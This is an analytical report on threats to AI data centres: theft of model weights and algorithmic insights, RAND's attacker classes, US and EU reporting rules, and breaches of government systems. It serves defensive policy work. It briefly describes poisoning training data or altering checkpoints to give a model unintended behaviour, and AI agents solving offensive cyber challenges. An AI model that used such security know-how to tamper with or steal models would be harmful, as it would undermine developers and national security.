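# Cyberespionage and Cyberattacks Against National AI Computing Infrastructure

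## What AI computing infrastructure holds and who would attack it

AI computing infrastructure consists of the data centres, chips, networks and power equipment that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Cyberespionage against this infrastructure means secretly entering its systems and copying the data they hold. A cyberattack, in the narrower sense, damages the systems, corrupts their work or stops it.

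The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the one Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from satellite images and permits that the site has about 1,037 megawatts of operating capacity. The city of San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI notes in its definition of an AI data centre that developers may use a single site to experiment on models, train them and deploy them, so an intruder at one campus might find models at all of these stages.

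### One model, from raw data to users

To build a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, a developer first collects text, images, audio and video. Much of this material is not secret. The American research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. The developer puts it in object storage, which keeps each item as a unit with its own identifier and can grow to enormous volumes. Software then cleans the data and cuts it into tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. The cleaned set is probably worth more to a rival than the raw one, because it reflects the developer's judgement about what to keep.

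Training turns this data into model weights, the numbers a model learns. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. During training, the chips process a batch of tokens, measure how far off the model's predictions were, and compute gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each weight needs. They then adjust the weights and start the next batch. Throughout, the weights, the gradients and the current data are in the chips' own memory.

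Copies of a model also accumulate in storage during training. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes sites so dense with hardware that something fails every day, sometimes every hour. The training software therefore keeps saving checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, so that engineers can restart a broken run from a recent one. A late checkpoint is close to the finished model and would be nearly as valuable to a thief. Yet *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that existing data-centre standards do not define checkpoints, weights or training runs as critical data.

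Developers then refine the model for particular tasks in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that capability gains increasingly come from this stage. Each round leaves behind another version of the weights.

To serve users, the developer loads the finished weights onto many groups of chips, possibly in several data centres. The chips often have to read the weights again for every token they produce, so each group needs its own copy nearby. The same machines handle users' requests, the model's answers and sometimes extracts from a customer's own documents. RAND observed that a commercial model has to be online almost all the time, which rules out the most obvious protection, disconnecting the machines that hold it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design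 for data centres that would have limited connectivity and fixed software in exchange for much stronger protection.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's 2024 study, locates the code on developers' hard drives and in documentation and collaboration tools, and a good part of the knowledge behind it in the heads of researchers and executives. Much of this code and knowledge is outside the data centre.

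### The parts of a training cluster

A training cluster is thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network so they can train one model together. Leading developers now use clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing side of such a site into computing, storage, access and management zones.

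The computing zone contains the accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) or custom designs such as Google's TPUs, and each has high-bandwidth memory in the same package. One network connects the chips within a rack, and another connects the racks.

In training, the networks matter as much as the chips because each chip computes gradients on its share of the data, and all of them must combine their results before any can take the next step. To make this fast enough, designers let machines read and write each other's memory directly. As a result, one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. The design also weakens security. Administrators of an ordinary company network can inspect and block traffic at set points, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that such points do not exist in the networks between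 accelerators.

The storage zone holds the datasets and checkpoints in tiers, with faster tiers costing more. Users and administrators log in through the access zone. This zone also contains the machines that move large datasets in and out and the gateway that receives requests from the public, so it is the zone most exposed to the internet. Some high-security sites set an egress limit on it, which caps how much data may leave in a given time.

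Administrators use the management zone to configure servers, grant permissions, schedule jobs and watch for anomalies. Controlling this zone is more useful to an attacker than controlling any single server, because it gives access to all of them. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the board that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when its main system is down.

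Power and cooling run on their own industrial control equipment. Guo and Tomlinson leave that equipment to a separate NIST project, but note that an attack on it could stop the computing as surely as an attack on the servers.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

RAND chose weights as the asset to protect first because they are the product of all the expensive parts of developing a model, including chips, data and research. Its 2024 study cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the structure of the model before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

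The files run to terabytes, which helps the defender because nobody can memorise them and it is hard to move them out of a building unnoticed.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. They include new architectures, recipes for training and post-training, and ways to run a model on fewer chips, and they are held in code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude weights, raw datasets and public knowledge from the term. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

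Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, compares the theft of two terabytes of weights with the theft of one kilobyte of the most useful recent secrets. Dean describes the secrets as about a million times smaller, but the two figures differ by a factor of about two billion. Either way, a cap on outgoing data that would hinder the theft of weights would not stop someone from carrying out a page of notes.

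Stolen weights and stolen insights are useful for different things. Weights can be used immediately, but they provide only one model, which becomes outdated. An insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. A spy who had obtained this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made each later model markedly more useful. Weights are more useful to a small criminal group, while a state with its own AI industry might well prefer insights.

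### Theft, tampering and disruption

Security specialists assess whether a system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Theft breaches confidentiality, and the owner may not notice because copying leaves the original in place.

A system has integrity if nobody has altered its data or software without permission. An attacker could tamper with an AI data centre by poisoning the training data, changing a checkpoint or editing the training code, which could weaken the model or give it behaviour its developer never intended. Tampering may be the hardest of the harms to detect, because training runs also go wrong without an attack.

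Availability means that authorised users can work with the system when they need it. An attacker can disrupt that work by flooding the public gateway with requests that need heavy computation, interrupting the flow of training data or shutting down the cooling.

In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker on data-centre security warned that attackers could use a company's leaked algorithmic secrets to plan better-informed sabotage. Yet both RAND studies focus on confidentiality and discuss tampering and disruption only briefly, so the most widely used terms for attackers on AI developers come from research on theft.

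### Five classes of attacker

That vocabulary is a scale of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. RAND published it in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce it unchanged. Each class sets an upper limit on the resources available to an operation.

| Class | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
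| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
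| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND pairs each class with a security level of the same number, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it.

The classes describe operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only the handful of targets that such a state most wants face OC5 operations. The class of operation a data centre faces therefore depends a good deal on how high a priority it is for a foreign government, which its owner has no way of knowing.

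These numbers are expert judgements, and RAND drew the lines between levels across what it regards as a continuum. It interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. Their views on which attacks are feasible converged for OC1 to OC3 but diverged for OC4 and OC5, where the public evidence is thinnest. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. The budgets can also mislead, because a state that can reuse its existing tools pays far less for another operation than a newcomer would. The scale mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret, so developers in countries whose intelligence services act against companies on their own soil have a harder task than the table suggests.

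AI has made the least capable attackers on the scale more dangerous since 2024. RAND first found that AI assistance gave people no statistically significant benefit on offensive cyber tasks. It then gave the same challenges to AI agents. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the agents solved each one in under an hour, with little guidance and for less than $20 in total. The challenges were contest exercises, not defended data centres, but an amateur with OC1's $1,000 can now buy skill that the scale's definitions assign only to higher classes.

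A shortage of skilled people has limited even states, the most capable attackers. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects, partly because attackers could not assemble enough experts and partly because they could not predict what their operations would do. AI agents might ease the shortage of experts sooner than they make the effects of operations easier to predict.

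### Why states care about company property

Companies own most of these sites, and one company may use a site that another owns. SpaceX owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, for example, but Anthropic has had use of it since June 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). Governments still treat such sites as national assets. The main reason, given by IAPS, is that armed forces, industry and critical infrastructure are coming to depend on the AI systems inside, so a breach can harm people who are neither shareholders nor customers. A company does not bear that wider harm, so IAPS concludes that it will probably spend too little on preventing it. Public ownership alone would not solve the problem, because foreign states frequently breach high-security government systems, according to IAPS.

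A state might attack for two main reasons. One is to catch up. Chinese developers are short of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Stolen weights would spare such a developer the training run, and stolen insights would let it do more with the chips it has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a country two years behind on methods would need about eight times the computing power for the same result.

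The other reason for an attack is to slow a rival down by corrupting its training runs or disabling its clusters. An attacker needs no AI industry of its own to benefit from this. Sabotage also appeals to a state that is ahead in AI and has little to gain from stealing.

IAPS names China and Russia as the likely adversaries of Western sites. Chinese state-sponsored groups are known to have entered critical American networks and stayed there unnoticed for months or years. It is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that they would use the same skills against AI data centres. Chinese sites are also at risk. In Dean's scenario, which is a forecast and not evidence of anyone's plans, China steals the leading American model in early 2027 and tightens its own security largely because it fears American sabotage.

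Every state with large clusters faces both threats, in different proportions. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so nobody needs to steal them. Their unreleased models and methods are still worth stealing, and their clusters can be disrupted like any others. The same holds for Europe and for the countries outside the West where IAPS expects many new sites to be built because of energy shortages and slow permitting at home. IAPS considers those sites especially vulnerable.

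## What reporting rules collect and what is already public

A reporting rule is a legal duty to tell a government about a computing cluster, a training run, energy use or a security incident. Officials want such rules because they can hardly plan a power grid around AI sites, or help protect them, without knowing more about them. But a spy who obtained the reports could also learn where a cluster is and how its owner guards it. How much the spy would gain depends on how much anyone could already piece together from permits, press releases and satellite images.

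### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The fullest American example is the Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered the department to collect information on "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The rule would have required this information to be collected quarterly.

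A company had to notify BIS by email every quarter if it did either of two things or planned to within six months. The first was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations, which are individual additions and multiplications. The second was acquiring, developing or coming to possess a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with its machines joined by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. A notice due on 15 April, for instance, had to include any such activity planned until 15 October.

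The notice was only the start. BIS would then send questions, and the company had 30 days to answer them. They had to cover these topics:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and cyber protection of the training process against sophisticated threats
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and the physical and cyber measures protecting them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done about them
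- anything else bearing on the models' safety and reliability or on national security

BIS could add topics. After its first report, a company had to file every quarter until it had affirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing to report. The department would have ended up with a running history of each large developer's plans and defences.

The order required anyone with a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The explanatory notice in the Federal Register (2024) repeats that duty, but the list of question topics in the rule itself does not include location. BIS could presumably have asked for it anyway, since the list was open-ended.

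The questions about defences came from the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about the industries that supply national defence. BIS argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would need these models, so the government had to know which ones were secure enough to use. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or more than 330 hours each even if all 15 reported. With so few respondents, removing company names from the answers would have done very little to hide who gave them.

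The reporting duty applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States, so a Chinese or European developer with no American presence did not have to report.

### How large a cluster the threshold covers

Nvidia's H100 was the standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule. It performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, meaning that the chip stores each number in 16 binary digits. The threshold therefore works out at

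10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5, or about 100,000 chips.

At 8-bit precision the same chip is twice as fast, so 50,000 would reach the threshold. BIS did not say which precision counts. An owner of 60,000 H100s would have been above the threshold only if 8-bit precision counted. The 8-bit reading seems better, because the rule refers to a theoretical maximum and developers train models partly in 8-bit arithmetic.

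BIS did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which is how chip makers count. It also said the figure excludes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia's highest advertised speeds assume sparsity, and if BIS had accepted them, 25,000 chips would have been enough to cross the reporting threshold.

The power draw is a little harder to estimate. An H100 uses up to 700 watts. Adding its share of the server's other parts and of the network brings that to about 1.3 kilowatts, and cooling and electrical losses raise it to perhaps 1.4. So 100,000 chips need around 140 megawatts, and 50,000 need around 70. These estimates assume full load, and an efficient site might use somewhat less. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has more than seven times the power that 100,000 chips would need.

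The two thresholds fit together. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would complete a reportable training run in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Real training reaches perhaps 40 per cent of a cluster's maximum speed, so the run would take a month. A cluster a tenth of the size could do the same run in ten months, and its owner would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

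A fixed threshold also covers smaller sites as chips improve. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, are a little more than twice as fast at 16 bits, so about 45,000 of them reach the threshold. BIS expected to update the figures for this reason.

BIS had already changed part of the definition. The order counted only machines in a single data centre, joined at more than 100 gigabits per second. BIS raised the speed threshold and dropped the single-site requirement. Under its wording, machines need only be "transitively connected", so if A connects to B and B to C, A and C belong to the same cluster. Several buildings with fast links between them might well have counted as one cluster, and a report on it would then have shown which sites work together, which is hard to tell from outside.

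### What became of the rule

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a commentary on chip exports, calls the order "now-repealed". No final rule followed, so no company has had to file a quarterly notice.

The government did collect some of the information. On 26 January 2024, well before it proposed the rule, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey was meant to satisfy the same part of the order, and the answers are presumably still in the department's files. The revocation also did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order the same collection again if Congress keeps the act in force.

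### Energy reporting

The US reporting rules that advanced most in 2026 covered electricity. In March the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, began three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. The agency had identified 196 companies with data centres there and asked each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, it said the topics included annual electricity use, on-site generation, floor area, year of construction, cooling and servers (EIA, 2026). The agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, wrote that a mandatory national survey would follow a second round of pilots in at least three more states.

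That mandatory survey has not begun. On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, of every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects 1,400 respondents, will take comments until 26 January 2027 and plans to run the survey later that year. It has not yet said whether answering will be compulsory. It has not published the questions either, but it allows fewer than nine hours for each response, compared with the hundreds BIS expected. EIA would publish only aggregate figures.

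The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), adds that a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report. It also says that on 1 December Congress passed a jobs and affordability bill that would add computing sites to an existing EIA form. If so, some data on these sites will enter the regular energy statistics whatever happens to the new survey.

Grid operators are also compiling lists. In July, PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, proposed a registry of large electricity users across 13 states. Users on it could have their power cut back during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). 商傳媒 reports that federal regulators have since approved a requirement for utilities to enter every user of 50 megawatts or more. A cluster at the Commerce threshold draws 70 to 140 megawatts by the estimate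 above, so the registry should include every such cluster that takes its power from PJM's grid. It will not show which large users are training AI models.

*Information Is Power*, a paper by Maksimov from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes compulsory reports that separate the electricity used for training from the electricity used to serve users. During training, demand can jump or fall in less than a second as the cluster alternates between computing and saving its progress, while serving users produces a steadier load. A grid operator needs to know the split to keep enough reserve power. An attacker could use the same figures to tell which sites train models, and a detailed enough record of a site's load might show when. Maksimov suggests that EIA anonymise and aggregate the data before release, so the public would not see the original forms but the agency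 would still hold them.

Since 2024, the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report floor area, installed power, energy and water use, and other measures to a European database each year. The EU publishes totals but treats the figures for individual sites as confidential. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

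Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, introduced in July, takes the opposite approach to confidentiality. Operators of sites that draw 25 megawatts or more would report the following every year, and the government would put the reports online:

- electricity use for each month, and peak demand for the year
- long-term power contracts and any generation on site
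- the type and total capacity of backup power, the hours it ran and the quantity of fuel stored for it
- water use, by month and by source

New sites would have to submit estimates 180 days before opening. The bill would override confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, and knowingly failing to report could cost $100,000 a day.

Most of this would help an attacker only a little, but anyone could use the figures for backup capacity and stored fuel to estimate how long a site would last without the grid. The bill allows national security exemptions only for sites that the federal government uses. Sites that work exclusively for the government would not have to report, and the White House budget office would set the terms for sites that serve both the government and private customers. A private campus that trains a leading model and has no federal customers would have to publish everything.

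Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act, a House bill from October, goes further on ownership. It would have EIA publish who owns existing and proposed data centres, how much energy and water they use, and whether the owners have signed secrecy agreements with public officials. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026).

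### Security and incident reporting

Security rules require only limited information about individual sites. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, requires cloud and data-centre providers to register with national authorities and give their names, office addresses, contact details, internet address ranges and the member states where they offer services. They do not have to list each data hall or say what it holds. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report roughly a month later. A company that runs a data centre only for its own use does not count as a data-centre provider under the directive, but the directive may still cover it for another reason, such as selling cloud services.

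California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that BIS used. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report a foreign intelligence service that quietly copied a model and kept it for its own use. California exempts the reports from its public records law.

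Congress also has a bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Moran, 2026), that would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. Warner's other July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would leave incident reporting voluntary and have NIST protect the confidentiality of those affected.

The compulsory part of Warner's bill would make providers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it, including the weights, the configuration files and the software needed to run it. The government might then hold a copy of a developer's most valuable asset, whereas the other rules would give it only a description of the developer's assets. The bill does not specify whether the NSA would test the model on its own machines or on the provider's. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement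 to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises developers to prepare to transfer sensitive material securely, which suggests that the firm's lawyers expect developers to hand over copies. A June 2026 executive order instead lets companies submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

King & Spalding thought it unlikely that Congress would pass either Warner bill in its current form before the session ended. So for now, no American rule of this kind requires a developer to tell the federal government where its clusters are, who holds its weights or how it protects them.

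### What outsiders can already see

Large data centres are hard to hide. They need planning permission, permits for their backup generators and a very large connection to the grid, and their owners usually want investors and customers to know about them. For *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) compiled information on 403 of the largest American sites, with an average capacity of 40 megawatts, without needing a reporting rule. They chose this class of data centre partly because it is so visible and well documented.

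They did have to estimate how much electricity the sites use. Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026) reported their total as roughly 82 terawatt-hours a year. Spread evenly over 403 sites and 8,760 hours, that is about 23 megawatts per site, a little under 60 per cent of the average capacity. Actual use at any one building could be quite different, and operators rarely publish it. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators, which found that only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's, and only Google disclosed how much its AI hardware used. Amazon's published total could include its warehouses and grocery stores.

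Outsiders can estimate the computing power of a single AI data centre, as Epoch AI does for the largest ones using permits, company statements and satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units in the images indicate roughly how much power the building can take. Images from different months show how construction is progressing. Epoch AI estimates the computing power inside from the power figure and what it knows about which chips the owner bought, and it publishes the results for anyone to use.

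Satellite imagery is also useful where there are fewer public records. Epoch AI used it to compare Huawei's site at Horinger with Colossus 2, and a foreign intelligence service with its own satellites could surely do better. But images are not much help in identifying who uses the chips if the tenant and the landlord both keep quiet. Outsiders know that Anthropic uses Colossus 2 because the arrangement became public.

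Plans are public too. Developers must tell the utility their expected peak demand when they apply for a grid connection, but many of these projects will never be built. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) quotes James Burke, the chief executive of the power company Vistra, as saying that connection queues were "overstated across the country", especially in Texas, because of speculation by developers. Burke's company sells power, so he has an interest in the matter, but he is acknowledging that some of the predicted demand for its product is not real.

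### How much a report would add

The locations of large, finished AI sites are largely public. The location is less likely to be public for a cluster rented inside a shared building, or for a proposed site whose backers have bound local officials to secrecy. Both Warner and Vindman thought such secrecy agreements were common enough to legislate about. One would also expect the power of AI sites to be largely public, and their defences, unannounced plans and the whereabouts of weights to be secret.

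Public power data covers only a site's capacity. For the most part, only the operator and the utility know how much power the site uses from month to month, let alone from second to second, and that usage would show activity inside.

Plans for training runs matter most. A large campus takes far longer than six months to build, so satellite images would usually reveal a new cluster before the owner had to include it in a Commerce notice. A training run has no comparable visible sign beforehand. An attacker who obtained a report of one would have learned when a developer's most valuable new weights would soon exist and when sabotage would harm the developer most.

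Outsiders can infer more about where model weights are stored than expected, because any site known to serve a company's model holds a copy of that model's weights. This inference doesn't work for unreleased models and checkpoints, but the Commerce rule might have revealed less about those than it seems to. BIS planned to ask who owned and possessed the weights, and a developer could perhaps have answered by naming a cloud company without giving an address.

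Of everything in these reports, the information about defences would save an attacker the most work. Developers publish general statements about their security, and California requires the large ones to do so, but nobody publishes a list of the measures at a particular site. A truthful answer to BIS would have come close to being such a list, and its omissions would have revealed the gaps.

| Reported item | Rule or proposal | Public source | What a report would add |
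| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location of a cluster | 2023 order | Permits, company announcements, satellite images | Rented or shared clusters, and which sites work together |
| Computing power | 2023 order | Estimates such as Epoch AI's | The exact figure |
| Ownership | Vindman bill | Announcements and property records, with gaps | Owners hidden by secrecy agreements |
| Power capacity or peak demand | PJM registry, EU directive, Warner data-centre bill | Permits, cooling equipment in satellite images | A measured figure in place of an estimate |
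| Electricity use of one site | EIA survey (annual), EU directive (annual), Warner data-centre bill (monthly) | Rarely any; most operators publish company totals | How busy the site is, and changes over time |
| Backup power and stored fuel | Warner data-centre bill | Generator permits, in part | How long the site could run without the grid |
| Planned clusters | Commerce rule | Announcements and grid filings, many of them speculative | Which projects are real, and their timing |
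| Planned training runs | Commerce rule | None, unless the developer announces them | Which developers plan large runs in the next six months |
| Possession of weights | Commerce rule | Known sites and partners for released models | Who holds unreleased models |
| Physical and cyber defences | Commerce rule | General policy statements | Measures actually in use, and their gaps |
| Red-team results | Commerce rule | Developers' own safety reports, in part | Weaknesses the developer chose not to publish |
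| Security incidents | NIS 2, SB 53, Moran bill | News reports and company statements | Incidents that never became public |

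## How reported information could leak and how to protect it

A report under the Commerce Department's proposed AI rule would have gone from a company to a government mailbox, then to analysts at BIS, and then into storage. It could have leaked at any of these points. In the Federal Register, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The rule was never finalized, so BIS never had to choose a method.

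The bureau has since begun to collect related data. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, sellers that report the transactions can ship advanced chips without the new licence to qualifying American-headquartered users in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Those reports will presumably show where American companies are building clusters abroad.

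### Sending the report

BIS wanted companies to send all quarterly notices to a single email address. It planned to set the format of the detailed answers later, so companies might have sent those another way. But a notice alone would have revealed a company's plans. BIS could also have demanded a corrected filing within 14 days and answers to follow-up questions within seven, which would have added to the correspondence.

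Email is more exposed in mailboxes than in transit, because mail servers usually encrypt the messages they send each other. Copies stay in the sender's and recipient's mailboxes, in backups, and in the mailbox of anyone an official forwards the message to. An intruder who gets into one account may be able to read years of messages. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, warned BIS about the practice of encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately. Someone who has broken into the mailbox then has both the file and the password.

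In 2023, intruders entered the unclassified email account of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. They had begun reading email at a number of organisations on 15 May and went unnoticed until Microsoft began to investigate on 16 June, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2023). They used a flaw in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft attributed the intrusion to a China-based group it calls Storm-0558. A federal review board later found that the group had entered mailboxes belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, some of them for at least six weeks, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*.

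The flaw was in the provider's cloud, so careful habits at Commerce might have made no difference. BIS didn't send out its first AI survey until January 2024, so the intruders can't have read any AI reports in Raimondo's mailbox. But the breach is evidence that email was vulnerable and that these intruders were interested in the department. A little more than a year after the breach, BIS still proposed to take AI notices by email.

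A breach at a bank regulator is a closer match. In February 2025, Microsoft warned the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) that an administrative account was interacting oddly with staff mailboxes. The OCC (2025) told Congress that the intruder had reached highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that its examiners used in their work. Banking Dive, citing Bloomberg, reported that the intruder accessed roughly 150,000 emails from more than 100 accounts, going back to May 2023. The intruder had therefore been able to read companies' confidential submissions for about 21 months before an outside firm noticed.

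In response, JPMorgan Chase quickly stopped sending information to the OCC electronically, and BNY and Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citi continued because it had not usually emailed its most confidential material. Companies are likely to share less with a regulator that fails to protect what they send.

### The agency's own systems

Intruders have also broken into BIS. *Computer System Under Attack* (Sipress, 2006), a Washington Post article, reported that the bureau had to replace hundreds of workstations and had blocked its staff from regular use of the internet for more than a month. Commerce officials traced the attack to websites registered with Chinese internet providers, but did not say who in China was responsible. The department said it had no evidence that anyone had taken data, but this is only mildly reassuring because a source told the Post that the attackers had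 used a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence. Five years earlier, government auditors had warned of "significant and pervasive" security weaknesses at Commerce.

BIS decides which American technology China may buy, so its files are already worth stealing. Reports on AI clusters would have made them more so. But the attack is 20 years old, so it is almost no evidence of how well BIS protects its systems today.

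The best precedent for a database of site defences comes from the chemical industry. Between 2007 and 2023, American chemical plants filed security documents through an online tool later run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, these documents could include the location of security features, the types of alarm, fence and lock, and the cybersecurity controls. In a letter to the plants, CISA (2024) added that the vulnerability assessments might have mentioned poor training or insufficient resources. BIS planned to ask AI developers for much the same kind of material.

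From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to the tool's Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, a device for logging in to a network remotely. The intruder exploited flaws in the appliance and installed a web shell, a program for running commands on it. Four days before the intrusion began, CISA had issued an emergency directive telling federal agencies how to deal with flaws in that product. Documents published by US Senator Grassley (2025) show that the intrusion also affected a second system, CISA Gateway. Grassley feared that this might expose information about how critical infrastructure operates.

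CISA's investigation found no theft of data and no access beyond the Ivanti device. In April 2024, before the investigation finished, the Department of Homeland Security had told Congress that CISA could not rule out access or theft "with a high degree of confidence" because it had limited visibility into an "antiquated" system. CISA had encrypted the files, but copies of the encryption keys were in the same environment, though CISA said the intruder could not have seen them. The department named no culprit, but said the tactics matched those in CISA's warnings about state-sponsored groups using Ivanti flaws.

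CISA found no theft, but the system it examined kept poor records of activity. The case shows that an intruder could reach the edge of a system where the government's cybersecurity agency stored site security plans. It does not show that anyone wanted the plans or read them, though a newer system with better logs might well have settled the question. Homeland Security also noted that much of the tool's information about plants might be publicly available. Information about the defences at an AI data centre is much less likely to be public.

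Two details matter for anyone designing an AI database. The tool still held submissions dating back to 2007, six months after the programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2023 and plants stopped filing. CISA discovered the intrusion on 26 January, but its letter to the plants is dated 20 June, nearly five months later. A data-centre operator whose guard arrangements might have leaked would want to change them within days.

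### Staff and records requests

An official with permission to read the reports could leak them without exploiting a software flaw. With at most 15 companies filing, one analyst could plausibly have read every report. BIS also surveys industry for other agencies, including the Defense Department, Homeland Security and NASA, so people outside the bureau might have received copies. Contractors add to the number of people with access. After its breach, the OCC (2025) told bank chief executives that it had strengthened oversight of the contractors managing its email system. Nobody has blamed a disloyal official for any of these breaches, so there is less evidence for insider leaks than for hacking.

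Section 705 of the Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing or disclosing reported information, and a wilful violation can bring up to a year in prison. The one exception is that the president may release the information after determining that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. A president might use this exception to share details with an ally. The section sets no procedure for that decision and does not require anyone to warn the company. The prohibition relies on the threat of American prosecution, so it does not restrain foreign intelligence services.

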